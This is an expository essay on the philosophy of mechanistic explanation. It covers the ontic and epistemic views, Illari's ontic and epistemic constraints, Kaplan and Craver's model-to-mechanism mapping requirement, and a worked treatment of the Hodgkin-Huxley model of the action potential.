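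The epistemic view can also account for general explanations, which the strong ontic view struggled to do, because one representation can stand for many systems. Bechtel and Abrahamsen deny that this generality has to come from laws. Researchers usually begin with one convenient case. They learned much about nerve signals by studying the squid's giant axon, which is large enough to work on easily, and much about how cells use oxygen by studying cow hearts, which slaughterhouses could supply. They then examine other species and organs and record how the mechanism varies. Bechtel and Abrahamsen compare this to how people group things under a concept. A penguin is a much less typical bird than a robin, but both count as birds because they are similar enough to the best examples.

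Nelson Goodman objected to such appeals to similarity because any two things are alike in countless ways. Bechtel and Abrahamsen reply that scientists seem to have an intuitive sense of which ways matter. This is true, but it leaves out what the scientists are sensing. Squid and human axons differ enormously in width, but both have channels that let ions through the membrane. The similarity matters more than the difference for explaining the action potential because the channels help to produce it. So we have to say something about the mechanism even to say when a representation applies to a new case.

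### What scientists choose to explain

Bokulich argues that scientists represent the phenomenon as well as the mechanism, whereas the versions of the epistemic view discussed so far treat only the mechanism as represented. She calls her view the "eikonic" conception, from the Greek word for a representation, and holds that scientists directly explain a phenomenon only as they conceive of it within their research programme.

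Her main example is human aggression, which the philosopher Helen Longino studied across several fields. Some researchers treat aggression as a lasting disposition, others as a kind of episode or as something that varies across a population. Among the possible causes, molecular behavioural geneticists measure genes but not family life or income, while researchers who study the social environment do the reverse. The two groups may be explaining different things, even though their explanations look like rivals. Something similar can happen within one field. Over a short period, storms shape a cliff and the slow rise of the land hardly matters. Over a long period the reverse is true, so two geologists can cite different causes for the same cliff without disagreeing.

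Bokulich does not claim that all scientific disagreements can be resolved this way. Doctors who blamed ulcers on stress and doctors who blamed bacteria were explaining the same thing, and one group was wrong. The epistemic view easily accommodates both situations, because two representations can compete to account for one phenomenon or turn out to answer different questions. Two mechanisms in the world cannot compete in this sense.

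In Bokulich's view, a phenomenon "as represented" is something a community of researchers shares, not a private mental state, and it comes before any particular drawing. Physicists, for example, must decide whether to treat an electron as a classical particle or as an excitation of a quantum field before they can choose a suitable diagram. She contrasts her view with that of Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who focus on individual thinkers and the figures they use.

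So we have to evaluate an explanation in two steps, asking first whether it accounts for the phenomenon as represented, and then whether that representation is adequate to the real phenomenon, given the question we want to answer. Bokulich notes that philosophers have said little about the second step, though a great deal can go wrong there. If psychologists defined aggression as a score on a badly designed questionnaire, they might explain the scores perfectly without learning anything about why people hit each other.

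In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik treats explaining as first of all an act of communication. Many causal patterns lie behind any phenomenon, and which of them belong in an explanation depends on what the audience is trying to find out. Hochstein (2023), in *Dimensions of explanation*, mentions an optimality model that explains why dung flies copulate for about 36 minutes. Optimality models calculate the trait that would serve an animal best. This one suits a biologist who wants to know why natural selection favoured that duration, but not a physiologist who wants to know what makes the fly stop. Potochnik argues that adding the details of inheritance to such a model would only obscure the pattern the biologist is looking for. She also stresses that biologists can use the model successfully only if evolution works in certain ways that the model does not represent.

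If an account of explanation starts from an audience, it matters which audience. A computational model of a neural circuit can be a good explanation even though it would mean nothing to a kindergarten class. Hochstein answers that the relevant audience for scientific explanations is working scientists. He cites a 2012 study by Braverman and colleagues, in which people with a strong background in science were less willing to call a text an explanation if they were told that it was unintelligible. This is evidence about how such people use the word. It suggests that they expect somebody to be able to follow an explanation, but it does not suggest that they think being easy to follow is enough.

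### A lecture about black holes

Jon's lecture, which attributes the action potential to black holes inside the cell, is the hardest case for all these versions. He could draw the black holes with arrows between them, and his students could imagine the drawing in motion. He could say that squid and humans have the same kind of black hole. If his colleagues adopted the theory, a whole research community could conceive of the phenomenon as he does. The lecture might also be exactly what the audience wanted. It has no fault as representation or communication, yet the students cannot explain the action potential. They would have no reason to expect that the pulse gets smaller when there is less sodium outside the cell.

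Craver compares the black-hole lecture with two others. In one, Jon gives an accurate account, but the students lack the background to follow it. In the other, his account is accurate and clear, but the students are thinking about their evening plans. Better teaching might help in the first case, and more attentive students in the second. Neither would help with the black-hole lecture, because making it clearer would only convince more people of a false account.

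Hempel had made a similar point in 1966. He noted that people have attributed frightening events to hidden powers, fate and God's inscrutable plans, and that such accounts may relieve their perplexity. He concluded that an account can satisfy people psychologically and still be inadequate for science.

Craver develops the objection against Paul Churchland's 1989 theory of explanation, which belongs to the epistemic family. Churchland thought Hempel was wrong about how scientists think, because brains do not operate on sentences of formal logic. He took brains to be networks of simple units with adjustable connections. Training gives such a network prototypes, which are patterns of activity that each stand for a typical case of something. When a few features of a new case activate a prototype, the network fills in the rest. For Churchland, to understand a phenomenon is to activate the right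 prototype and so to grasp it as an instance of a general type.

Craver replies that this describes almost everything a brain does. Patterns of activity also control our balance and direct our eye movements, and nobody would call that understanding. Even recognition, which is much closer to what Churchland has in mind, is not explanation. We may recognise a man called Ike in a crowd by his walk and hairline, but these features do not explain why he became a bookie.

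Knowing Ike better does not solve the problem. Suppose our prototype of him is of a gang member who left school early, weighs 210 pounds, plays the guitar and idolises Johnny Ramone. His gang membership, and perhaps his leaving school early, help to explain why he is a bookie, and his idolising Johnny Ramone helps to explain why he plays the guitar. His weight explains neither. All these features come to mind when we think of him, but the prototype does not mark which of them is relevant to which question.

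Churchland also described prototypes for sequences of events, such as food cooking when someone heats it. But a brain can also learn that a ball game follows the national anthem, and the anthem does not explain the game. Churchland saw that he needed to distinguish real causal processes from mere sequences, but left that for later. He also said he was not trying to give norms for explanation. Craver's criticism therefore does not refute his theory as psychology, and Craver does not claim it does. Craver allows that a network could learn to represent causes and relevance. But to say what the network must learn, we would have to say what causes and relevance are, and these are not features of networks.

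This criticism applies less to Bechtel and Abrahamsen than to Churchland. On their account, a model must show how parts and operations produce the phenomenon, and a mental picture of Ike's hairline does not do this. Jon's drawing of black holes, however, appears to do so. It fails only a requirement they mention briefly, that a correct model accurately describes the relevant aspects of the real mechanism.

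### Felt and factive understanding

Defenders of the epistemic view reply that Jon's lecture fails by epistemic standards too. "Know" is a success term, meaning that people can know only what is true, so nobody can know that black holes produce action potentials. Many philosophers treat "understand" the same way. Hochstein quotes Jonathan Waskan's example that alchemists felt they understood combustion, whereas chemists really do understand it. The alchemists had felt understanding, the feeling that something makes sense, but lacked the chemists' factive understanding, which requires getting the relevant facts right.

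Wright draws this distinction in a footnote, saying that understanding, but not the sense of understanding, is a standard for good explanation. Bokulich also insists that understanding is more than an "Aha!" feeling. Potochnik, following Catherine Elgin, asks only that a claim be "true enough", meaning that we can safely neglect any departure from the truth. This standard is looser and depends partly on our purposes, but no ordinary purpose would make the black holes true enough.

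The reply succeeds because Craver's example would refute a theory that none of these philosophers holds, namely that an explanation is whatever gives an audience the feeling of understanding. Wright also denies that if explaining is a form of communication, only the norms of good communication apply to it. A theory can treat explanations as messages and still require them to be objective and to get the causes right. He says that defenders of the epistemic view can gladly adopt a less metaphorical version of the norms Craver proposed in 2007.

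Bokulich, and Wright and Van Eck, also treat "explanation" as a success term. If they are right, the stress theory of ulcers was only a failed attempt at an explanation, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen can no longer argue from the existence of incorrect explanations. Ordinary usage does not settle the question. Craver says at one point that Jon gives his class a false explanation, and a few pages later that Jon does not explain the action potential to them at all. It seems best to let "explanation" cover failed attempts and to require success only of good explanations and of understanding. The argument from incorrect explanations then stands, whatever its strength, and Jon still fails to give a good explanation.

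### What success requires

Calling understanding a success term implies that people can fail to understand, but it doesn't specify what success requires. Truth is part of the answer, but an example from Craver shows why it is not enough. Suppose that one neuron, C, sends signals to two others, A and B, which do not influence each other. A researcher who has never heard of C may find that A's activity predicts B's. Her model is accurate and her evidence is excellent, so she knows that the two go together, but she does not know why B fires.

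She therefore has knowledge, but not the kind that explains. Wright and Van Eck concede in a note that defenders of the epistemic view sometimes fail to say what turns a description into an explanation. In this case, the researcher needs to know that C drives both neurons, which is a fact about how the cells are connected. No improvement in the form of her model, such as turning the equation into a diagram or animating it, would supply this fact, and neither would teaching the model to others.

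A defender of the epistemic view might try to define success by a virtue that representations have on their own, such as unification. Chrysostomos Mantzavinos defends the explanations of neoclassical economics this way. He says they count as explanations within the field because they bring many kinds of market behaviour under a few principles, even though its textbooks ignore causal processes. Hochstein answers that we cannot tell whether such a model unifies anything without looking at real markets. If its assumptions about them are false, it may only group together correlations that happen to hold for now, or it may unify the behaviour of markets that do not exist.

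Another option is to count an explanation as successful if a community accepts it. Jon's lecture would then explain the action potential as soon as enough neuroscientists believed it, which the appeal to factive understanding was meant to avoid. Bokulich gives communities a large role but does not take this option. She thinks even a fictional model can give factive understanding, but only if it leads scientists to correct conclusions about the phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines which conclusions are correct.

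On the epistemic view, we can therefore define an explanation without mentioning the system it explains, but we must mention that system to say what makes the explanation succeed. The explanation is still a representation rather than a mechanism, just as a map is still a map when we judge it by the landscape.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen's own history of cell biology contains a good example. The Golgi apparatus, a structure seen in stained cells, was discovered in the nineteenth century, but until the 1960s many biologists suspected that it was an artefact of the staining. In 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade argued for this view and showed that they could produce similar structures from materials much like those used in the stains. Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the region of the Golgi apparatus, where the cell packs them for release, and serious researchers stopped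 doubting that it existed. A drawing of the cell that included the Golgi apparatus was as easy to read in 1949 as it was later, but biologists came to trust it because of what they had learned about cells.

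## From what explanations are to what makes them good

Defenders of the strong ontic view and of the epistemic view apply the word "explanation" to different things, but both regard Jon's lecture about black holes as a failure, for much the same reason. To build on this kind of agreement, Illari (2013) suggested in *Mechanistic Explanation* that mechanists stop arguing about what explanations are and ask which standards good ones meet.

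Illari divides the standards for *good* explanations into two kinds. Ontic constraints come from the system that scientists are explaining. A model of the heart, for instance, should show the heart with the chambers and valves it really has. Epistemic constraints come from the people who use the explanation, who must be able to follow it and often want to apply it to other hearts. Illari leaves aside what makes something an explanation in the first place.

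She admits that this may look like changing the subject, but argues that the old debate had stalled because each side argued from a premise that the other denied. Craver built his account on criteria for good explanation that are almost all causal, while Bechtel began from the claim that explaining is a human activity. The old question also forced a choice, because nobody could say that explanations are both things in the world and representations of them, but one model can easily meet both ontic and epistemic standards.

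Some older objections to the ontic view lose their force once the question is what makes an explanation good. Bechtel objected that, on the ontic view, something that no longer exists would have to explain something that still exists. Illari illustrates this with messenger RNA, a copy of a gene that the cell uses as a template for building a protein. The cell usually breaks the copy down soon after use, while the protein remains. It is odd to say that a vanished molecule now explains the protein. But biologists can still describe the molecule, and their description is good only if it is right about what the molecule did.

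### Ontic constraints in Bechtel, epistemic constraints in Craver

Illari argues that the leading figures on each side already accept both kinds of constraint. For Bechtel, she cites his work with Robert Richardson on how scientists discover mechanisms. Psychologists who divide remembering into encoding, storage and retrieval give what Bechtel and Richardson call a functional decomposition, a list of operations that would together produce the phenomenon. Anatomists who divide the brain into regions and cells give a structural decomposition. Localising an operation means finding the part that performs it.

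For Bechtel, a functional decomposition alone is not yet a mechanistic explanation, because it describes only how the system might work. Researchers also have to localise the operations in real parts. If they can find no part that performs "storage", they may learn that they have divided up the task wrongly. A clear flow chart of memory can still fail this test because of facts about the brain. Illari concludes that Bechtel recognises ontic constraints, though he does not call them that.

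Bechtel applies the same standard to equations and computer simulations, which Craver tends to distrust as parts of a mechanistic explanation. In a 2011 paper that Illari quotes, he says that scientists run a simulation to find out whether a proposed mechanism would produce the phenomenon. He adds that they should judge the simulation partly by whether experimenters can find its parts and operations using the usual methods of taking mechanisms apart. A program that reproduced a cell's daily rhythm using invented enzymes would therefore be a poor explanation of the rhythm, even if its curves fitted the data well.

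Craver states that we cannot work out from the mechanism alone how to draw a diagram, organise a lecture or build a usable model. Mechanisms are often too complicated to communicate directly, and the people who explain them have limited minds and particular purposes. Illari also points to Craver's earlier work with Lindley Darden on the discovery of how cells make proteins. Craver and Darden describe the biologists as filling in a schema, an outline of the mechanism that they often drew as a diagram. When results did not fit, Francis Crick listed alternative hypotheses that located the problem at different stages of the outline, which would hardly have been possible with a diagram too crowded to read.

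Illari's inference that Craver and Bechtel agree is a little too generous, because they agree that there are two kinds of constraint but disagree about which is more fundamental. Craver finds questions about usable models interesting, but he calls them "downstream" from the question of what counts as an explanation. On his view, a model explains because it describes the right things in the world, and ease of use only helps people benefit from it. Bechtel would not accept that usability is secondary in this way.

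### The dispute over priority

Craver's boldest statement is that a text or model conveys explanatory information about a phenomenon "when and only when" it describes the phenomenon's ontic explanations. The "only when" part rules out Jon's black holes, since a lecture that describes nothing responsible for the action potential conveys no explanatory information about it. The "when" part says that any representation that describes what is responsible conveys such information, whatever its other faults.

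The second claim is doubtful as it stands. Jon's accurate lecture contains explanatory information but conveys none to students who lack the right background. Craver could replace "convey" with "contain", and his formula would then describe the content of a representation, whether or not anyone comes to understand the phenomenon.

He puts ontic constraints first mainly because of what he calls an "asymmetric direction of fit", meaning that we correct the lecture to match the ions, never the reverse. He also holds that the norms of explanation follow from scientists' existing commitment to describing the relevant structures in the world.

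Illari replies to two of Craver's arguments with parallel ones that Bechtel or Wright could use. The table paraphrases Craver's arguments on the left and gives Illari's parallels on the right.

| | For the priority of ontic constraints | For the priority of epistemic constraints |
|---|---|---|
| First argument | A model can lead us to expect a phenomenon without explaining it. So explanations must also identify what is responsible for the phenomenon. | Someone can identify what is responsible for a phenomenon without explaining it. So explanations must also convey understanding. |
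| Second argument | Scientists' methods of discovery and testing serve the goal of revealing the structures that explain phenomena. We cannot separate explaining from this goal. | Scientists' methods of modelling and communicating serve the goal of an understanding they can share. We cannot separate explaining from this goal. |

The first argument on each side has plausible premises. Someone who hears the national anthem can expect a ball game without knowing why the game begins. On the other side, Illari imagines a visitor to a laboratory who asks what is producing some effect, and a scientist who answers by pointing at the cause. The scientist may be right, but the visitor has learned very little. Most people know about as little about the origin of their eye colour, only that it has something to do with their genes.

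These arguments establish that a good explanation needs both accuracy about causes and intelligibility, but not that either is more fundamental, since neither expecting a phenomenon nor picking out its cause is enough to explain it. To rank them, Craver needs the further premise that explanation mainly aims to reveal the structure of the world, and Bechtel needs the premise that it mainly aims to produce a model that people can understand, manipulate in their minds and communicate. Each premise already assumes the ranking it is supposed to support. The second pair of arguments has the same problem, since each starts from one goal of science and leaves out the other. Illari therefore accepts both aims and puts neither first.

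Illari's reply works against the arguments in the table, but less well against the direction of fit. She herself notes that what scientists find intelligible changes as they learn more. Newton's idea that bodies attract each other across empty space once seemed unintelligible, and physicists now call the equations of quantum mechanics elegant. In these cases people adjusted their sense of what is intelligible to fit the world, and the adjustment never runs the other way.

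This gives Craver a modest kind of priority, which fits the black-hole lecture, where greater clarity did not fix the problem. Our needs still matter a great deal in choosing which truths to include in a model, since a model that included every true detail would be useless. Leaving out a detail does not by itself make the rest of the model wrong. So epistemic constraints can properly determine how much of a mechanism a model describes, but they cannot make a false claim about its causes correct.

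It can be hard to tell whether a feature of a model comes from an ontic or an epistemic constraint. Illari distinguishes two sorts of epistemic constraint. Some concern only presentation, as when textbooks draw DNA, messenger RNA and ribosomes in different colours to help students, though nobody thinks the molecules have those colours. Others concern what scientists select for a model and how general, simple and unified they make it. A model may be simple because the system is simple or because people prefer simple models. Illari thinks that scientists will often be unable to tell which at the time, and that only later research can settle the question.

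### Discovery before accuracy

Other philosophers thought this balance gave too little weight to epistemic standards. In 2015 Dingmar van Eck argued that Illari had left out how the two kinds of constraint are related. As Gim summarises the argument, scientists must satisfy epistemic norms for identifying causal roles before they can apply any ontic norm.

A component's causal role is what it contributes to the working of the mechanism. The heart contributes to circulation by pumping, but it also makes a thumping noise that contributes nothing. Without knowing which of these moves the blood, a researcher could not tell whether a model of circulation that left out the noise was a good one. Researchers have to use experiment and inference to find out. Van Eck concludes that epistemic constraints are more fundamental, because researchers cannot apply ontic constraints until they know what each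 part contributes.

In one of Van Eck's cases, biologists want to explain how nervous systems developed in long-extinct animals. They cannot inspect those mechanisms, so they cannot directly follow the instruction to make the model match the mechanism. Instead, they justify what they put into their models by what they know of related mechanisms in living animals.

The argument shows that researchers must discover causal roles before they can *tell* whether a model meets an ontic constraint. But a model may meet the constraint before anyone can tell. The first person to suggest that bacteria cause ulcers was right about the cause even if the evidence was still poor. A causal role is also a fact about the system. When experimenters find that a part does not do what they thought, they have to change the model to fit what the part does.

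Van Eck and Craver can therefore both be right about priority, because Van Eck means the task scientists have to complete first and Craver means what makes the finished model a good one. The term "epistemic constraint" has also changed its meaning. Illari used it mostly for what makes a model usable, such as simplicity, whereas Van Eck uses it for the work of gathering evidence. A model can easily do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

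### The problem of scope

Sheredos raised a different difficulty in 2016. Neuroscientists often speak of "the mechanism of the action potential", and he asked which mechanism they mean. Researchers in different laboratories study different neurons. They share a conception of a *type* of mechanism, but he insists that this conception is not itself a mechanism. The cells also differ, so a model that closely fits the pyramidal cells of the cortex will fit the much faster-firing Purkinje cells less well.

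Sheredos inferred that generality and systematicity are epistemic norms independent of ontic ones. A general explanation covers many cases, and a systematic one groups its cases under a rule that specifies what they have in common. In a passage that Oleksowicz quotes, he writes that these norms make an explanation's scope intelligible, that is, they show which cases it is supposed to cover. Scientists need to know this scope before they can decide where to test the explanation.

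If he is right, we cannot add these norms to the ontic ones and expect a good explanation to meet them all. Craver acknowledges part of the problem when he says that a fully detailed description of one system frustrates the search for generalisations, which he regards as a central goal of science. Relatedly, Hochstein thinks that every explanation has a communicative, a representational and an ontic dimension, so it can appear to be subject to incompatible norms.

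Sheredos responded by treating good explanatory practice as a process with distinct phases. Scientists succeed by ontic standards in some phases and by epistemic standards in others. The research on squid axons suggests how this might work. While physiologists were measuring currents in a squid's axon, they had to describe that axon accurately. When they proposed that other neurons work in a similar way, they were deciding how widely their model should apply, which no measurement on the squid could settle. When they then tested cells from other species, accuracy about particular cells mattered again.

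This picture is more realistic than Illari's list of two aims to meet together. It also supports Sheredos's claim that scope comes first in one respect, since nobody can judge a model's accuracy without knowing what it is a model of. But he goes too far when he denies that facts about the world can matter in their own right to a general explanation, as defenders of the ontic view need them to. Suppose a model represents all neurons of a certain category as having channels that open when the voltage across the membrane rises. No general neuron exists for the model to match. Yet once researchers have chosen the category, the description is true or false of each neuron in it, and if enough of them lack such channels, researchers will have to narrow the category or give up the model.

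### Whether an ontic constraint concedes the debate

Wright and Van Eck support Illari's attempt to move the discussion forward but doubt that philosophers can skip the question of what explanations are. They say nobody could sort good apples from bad without first knowing what apples are. This requirement is too strict, since music critics can tell a good performance of a symphony from a bad one even though philosophers still disagree about what a symphony is. But the critics do need to know that they are judging the performance and not the score.

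Illari also has to decide whether her standards apply to mechanisms or to descriptions of them, and she says they apply to descriptions. Mechanisms "simply are", she writes, so when Craver looks for standards he must be interested in how features of mechanisms constrain what we say about them.

Her critics take this to settle the older debate in their favour. Only a representation can be accurate or inaccurate about a mechanism, so only a representation can satisfy an ontic constraint. According to Wright and Van Eck, philosophers who say that good explanations satisfy ontic constraints thereby accept that explanations are representations. The "weaker" ontic view would then be a version of the epistemic view. They find the same concession in Glennan's 2017 book, where he writes that "explanation always requires representation". Oleksowicz similarly describes the current discussion of norms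 as a debate within the epistemic camp.

Bokulich cites Illari's remark for the same purpose. She argues that if the constraints apply to descriptions, philosophers should first work out what a representational conception of explanation looks like and then ask what form the constraints should take. In her earlier paper on fictional models, she argued that even a weaker version of the ontic conception fails.

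In his 2019 reply, Sheredos makes three points against the charge. The first is that someone who recognises several senses of "explanation" can say that texts are good explanations when they track ontic explanations. Craver takes this position, and he does not claim that all explanations are ontic. He treats an ontic constraint as a demand that explanations in one sense match explanations in another, so he can accept it without giving up the ontic sense.

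This reply saves Craver from contradiction, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt his terminology. A philosopher can demand that texts match mechanisms without calling the mechanisms explanations. Someone who has dropped the ontic sense of "explanation" and kept only the constraint cannot use this reply, and has indeed accepted the epistemic account of what explanations are.

Sheredos next asks why the epistemic side should claim victory. Its defenders admit that an explanation's success depends partly on the world, so their opponents could accuse *them* of conceding. The answer depends on which question the two sides were debating. Bechtel and Wright always held that explanations are representations of real mechanisms, so they give up nothing by saying that the mechanism determines whether the representation is right. The admission would be a concession only for someone who thought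 that a representation's form, or its effect on an audience, was enough to make it a good explanation.

Finally, Sheredos responds to Wright and Van Eck's suggestion that an ontic constraint is little more than the truism that explanations should be accurate. He argues that it is far from obvious what a *general* explanation should be accurate about. Wright and Van Eck had themselves argued that general explanations do not correspond to the particular causes that act in the world, so they can hardly treat it as obvious that such explanations describe the world. This is his best reply, but it defends the constraint as a subject for further work and does not show that explanations are ever ontic.

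The charge of concession is correct about the label. In "ontic constraint", "ontic" indicates where a standard comes from and implies nothing about what explanations are. The mechanism supplies the standard by which we judge the model, as a landscape does for a map. Accepting such constraints therefore doesn't support the strong ontic view, and those who accept them may mislead readers if they call their position a version of it.

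The charge would count against the requirement itself only if the critics showed that a representation can be a good explanation without being constrained by the system it represents, and they don't argue that. Wright and Van Eck say that every version of the epistemic view implies that explanatory knowledge satisfies ontic constraints. Bokulich rejects the ontic conception altogether, but still lists ontic constraints on scientific explanation alongside communicative and epistemic ones, and adds that the form they take depends on the inquiry. If we replace "ontic explanations" with "causes and mechanisms" in Craver's formula, Jon's lecture about black holes still fails, and he would have to make the same changes to fix it.

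## What must a model match, and in how much detail?

A model can be true of a system and still explain nothing about it, so an ontic constraint must require more than truth. Craver finds the additional requirements in four distinctions that scientists already make among accurate models. He argues that, for each distinction, a fact about the system determines how a model is classified.

### Accurate models that do not explain

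Light bends when it passes from air into water. By Snell's law, the sine of the angle in the air is about 1.33 times the sine of the angle in the water (both measured from the perpendicular), so a beam that arrives at 45 degrees continues at about 32. The law describes how all such beams bend but doesn't explain why. To explain that, we have to say what about the way light propagates produces the regularity, for instance that light travels more slowly in water. Making the law more precise would not supply this fact.

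Predicting also differs from explaining. The researcher who had never heard of neuron C, which drives both A and B, could predict B's firing from A's but not explain it. Her model gets the wiring wrong, since silencing A would leave B firing as before. Other predictions run from effect to cause. With functional magnetic resonance imaging, researchers can reliably infer from the oxygen in a region's blood that its neurons are active. But the blood flow does not explain the neurons' activity, because the activity changes the blood flow.

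A model can also be flawed because it includes irrelevant truths. People with yellow fingers often get lung cancer, but a model of Carla's cancer shouldn't include the colour of her fingers. Smoking causes both the stains and the cancer, and cleaning the fingers does nothing for the lungs. Craver therefore says that an explanatory text should include all the relevant factors and no others.

Finally, a model may be a sketch. The division of memory into encoding, storage and retrieval is a sketch as long as "storage" is a filler term for something researchers have yet to find. What the sketch leaves out depends on what the brain actually does at that stage, and a researcher who finds out can say how memory would differ if that part of the brain were different. A model can be more or less of a sketch, but whether neuron A influences neuron B is not a matter of degree.

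These facts determine where the lines fall only after someone has decided what to explain. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, give the example of Anna, who heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, helps to explain the popping because it shows how the volume would have differed if she had heated the balloon less. But if Anna asks why gases expand when heated, the law only restates her question in mathematical form, and she needs an explanation in terms of molecules. The popping calls for an etiological explanation, which cites earlier causes, while the expansion calls for what Salmon called a constitutive one.

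James Woodward and Michael Rescorla objected that mechanists must deny that the gas law explains anything. Siegel and Craver answer that this objection conflates Anna's two questions, and they give the same answer about Rescorla's own example, Bayesian models of perception. These models describe how the visual system combines the light on the retina with expectations from past experience. Such a model can explain why John sees a green circle, but not why his visual system works in a roughly Bayesian way. This reply seems right. It also means that the same equation can explain one thing and only describe another, so "merely descriptive" is not a fixed property of a law or a model.

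### The mapping requirement

For constitutive explanations, mechanists have tried to say exactly what a model must match. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a model in systems or cognitive neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if there is a plausible mapping between its elements and those of the mechanism. Their "model-to-mechanism mapping" requirement, or 3M, has two clauses:

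- (a) The model's variables stand for things in the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon. These may be components, activities, properties or features of its organisation.
- (b) Where the model makes one variable depend on another, a causal relation holds between the corresponding components.

The equation for a watch's minute hand fails clause (a) because it has no variable for the gears. A drawing that includes all the right gears but shows the hands driving the spring satisfies clause (a) but fails clause (b).

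Kaplan and Craver discuss a model of finger movement. If people wag their two index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, at a certain speed they slip into moving them in mirror image. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with an equation for the fingers' relative phase, which is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. The equation captures the switch well. But relative phase is a feature of the movement we want to explain, and it does not stand for anything in the brain or muscles that coordinates that movement. Kaplan and Craver conclude that the model describes the switch without explaining it.

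The requirement has a strict and a lenient reading. On the strict reading, every variable must correspond to something in the mechanism, so a single parameter added to fit the curve disqualifies the whole model. In a version Kaplan published alone in the same year, a model explains "to the extent that" it maps onto the mechanism, so such a parameter only weakens the explanation. Siegel and Craver now read the requirement leniently. They hold that an explanatory model must reveal some details of the mechanism, but deny that 3M demands all of them. This reading is easier to defend, but it rules out little more than models that merely redescribe the phenomenon.

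### The Hodgkin–Huxley model

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a harder case because, at least in 1952, only part of it mapped onto the mechanism. Working on the giant axon of the squid, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley found that an action potential depends on the membrane's conductance, which is how easily it lets a given ion through. At rest, the membrane largely stops sodium ions from flowing into the axon and potassium ions from flowing out. When a stimulus pushes the voltage past a threshold, the sodium conductance rises, sodium rushes in, and the voltage shoots up. The potassium conductance then rises, potassium leaves, and the voltage falls back.

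The model's main equation adds up the currents across the membrane:

*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *g*ₖ(*V* − *V*ₖ) + *g*ₙₐ(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) + *g*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ)

Here *I* is the total current, *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and each *g* is a conductance. *V*ₖ is the voltage at which potassium would have no net flow, so *V* − *V*ₖ measures the force driving potassium across the membrane. *V*ₙₐ and *V*ₗ are the corresponding voltages for sodium and the leak. Multiplying a conductance by its driving force gives a current, by Ohm's law.

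| Term | What it stands for in the axon |
|---|---|
| *C* d*V*/d*t* | charge building up on the two sides of the membrane |
| *g*ₖ(*V* − *V*ₖ) | the current of potassium ions |
| *g*ₙₐ(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) | the current of sodium ions |
| *g*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ) | a small, steady leak of other ions, mainly chloride |

The conductances for sodium and potassium change during the spike, so each needs an equation of its own. For potassium it is

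*g*ₖ = 36*n*⁴ mS/cm²

The conductance can be at most 36 millisiemens per square centimetre of membrane, and *n* is a variable between 0 and 1 that depends on voltage and time. It changes at the rate α(1 − *n*) − β*n*, where α and β depend on the voltage. At rest, α is about 0.0582 per millisecond and β is 0.125, so *n* settles where the two terms balance, at 0.0582/(0.0582 + 0.125), or about 0.32.

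Raising the unrounded value, 0.318, to the fourth power gives about 0.0102, and multiplying by 36 gives a resting conductance of about 0.37. If *n* rises to 0.7 during the spike, *n*⁴ is about 0.24 and the conductance is about 8.6. So the conductance grows more than twentyfold when *n* slightly more than doubles. The sodium equation has the same form, with two variables, *m* and *h*, in place of *n*. As the voltage rises, *m* grows quickly and *h* shrinks more slowly, so the sodium conductance rises and then falls.

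The Hodgkin-Huxley model reproduced the size and shape of the action potential with an accuracy unprecedented in physiology. The Physiological Society's *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers* (2022) also covers the model's treatment of the refractory period, the interval after a spike when the axon cannot readily fire again, and of anode break excitation, a spike that follows the end of an inhibiting current.

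Much of the Hodgkin-Huxley model satisfies the mapping requirement. The currents are real movements of ions, and Hodgkin and Huxley could manipulate the sodium and potassium currents separately. The dependencies are also real. In both the membrane and the equations, changing the conductance changes the current, which changes the voltage, which changes the conductance again.

The problem lies in *n*, *m* and *h*, because Hodgkin and Huxley chose the expressions for them to fit the measurements and keep the calculations manageable. They did suggest a physical meaning for *n*⁴, which was that potassium might cross at a given place only when four particles are all in position there. If each particle is independently in position with probability *n*, all four are in position with probability *n*⁴. But they warned that quite different equations might have fitted just as well, and that the success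 of theirs was no evidence for the particles. They had shown when and by how much the membrane changes its conductance, but they did not know how it does so.

Later research partly confirmed Hodgkin and Huxley's guess. As Arnon Levy recounts in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, the potassium channel is a protein with four subunits, but these twist to open a water-filled pore rather than travel across the membrane.

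These subunits were in the squid's axon in 1952, although no one knew about them. If clause (a) requires only correspondence, then *n* already satisfied it, at least roughly. But Kaplan and Craver ask for a *plausible* mapping, and plausibility depends on evidence. In 1952 the evidence supported the mapping for the currents but hardly supported it for *n*. The requirement therefore combines an ontic standard with an epistemic one, much as Van Eck's argument about causal roles would suggest.

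### A gap or an abstraction?

Craver grants that the conductance equations in the Hodgkin-Huxley model are surprisingly accurate but says they leave it "utterly mysterious" how the membrane changes its conductance. In 2007 he wrote that the action potential was "not merely modeled but explained" only when biologists discovered the molecular mechanisms. Levy finds a milder view elsewhere in Craver's work, that the model is a partial explanation, a sketch that leaves out the ion channels. On this reading, the structural biologists who worked out the shape of the channels completed the explanation that Hodgkin and Huxley had begun.

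Levy thinks this misses their main achievement. He agrees that the model offers little on what makes the membrane's conductance change, but he separates that question from how events in a great many molecules add up to a spike in a whole cell. To answer the second question, he argues, we need only what he calls the discrete gating picture, and not the shape of the gates. In this picture, each gate lets through one kind of ion and is either open or shut. The voltage affects its chance of being open, and it opens and shuts independently of its neighbours.

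Suppose a patch of membrane contains 10,000 potassium channels, each with a probability of 0.24 of being open. On average 2,400 are open, and chance typically shifts that number by only about 43, or less than 2 per cent. So although the current through each channel jumps on and off at random, the current through the patch is nearly smooth. The smooth equation for *g*ₖ describes the patch, and *n*⁴ is the proportion of its channels that are open.

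Levy admits that Hodgkin and Huxley never stated this picture explicitly, but he thinks it underlies their calculations, and they had some evidence for it. They looked for the electrical signature that ions would leave if carrier molecules moved them across the membrane, and did not find it. They also found that warming the axon made the conductance change faster without raising its maximum, as one would expect if heat speeds up the gates but does not add any.

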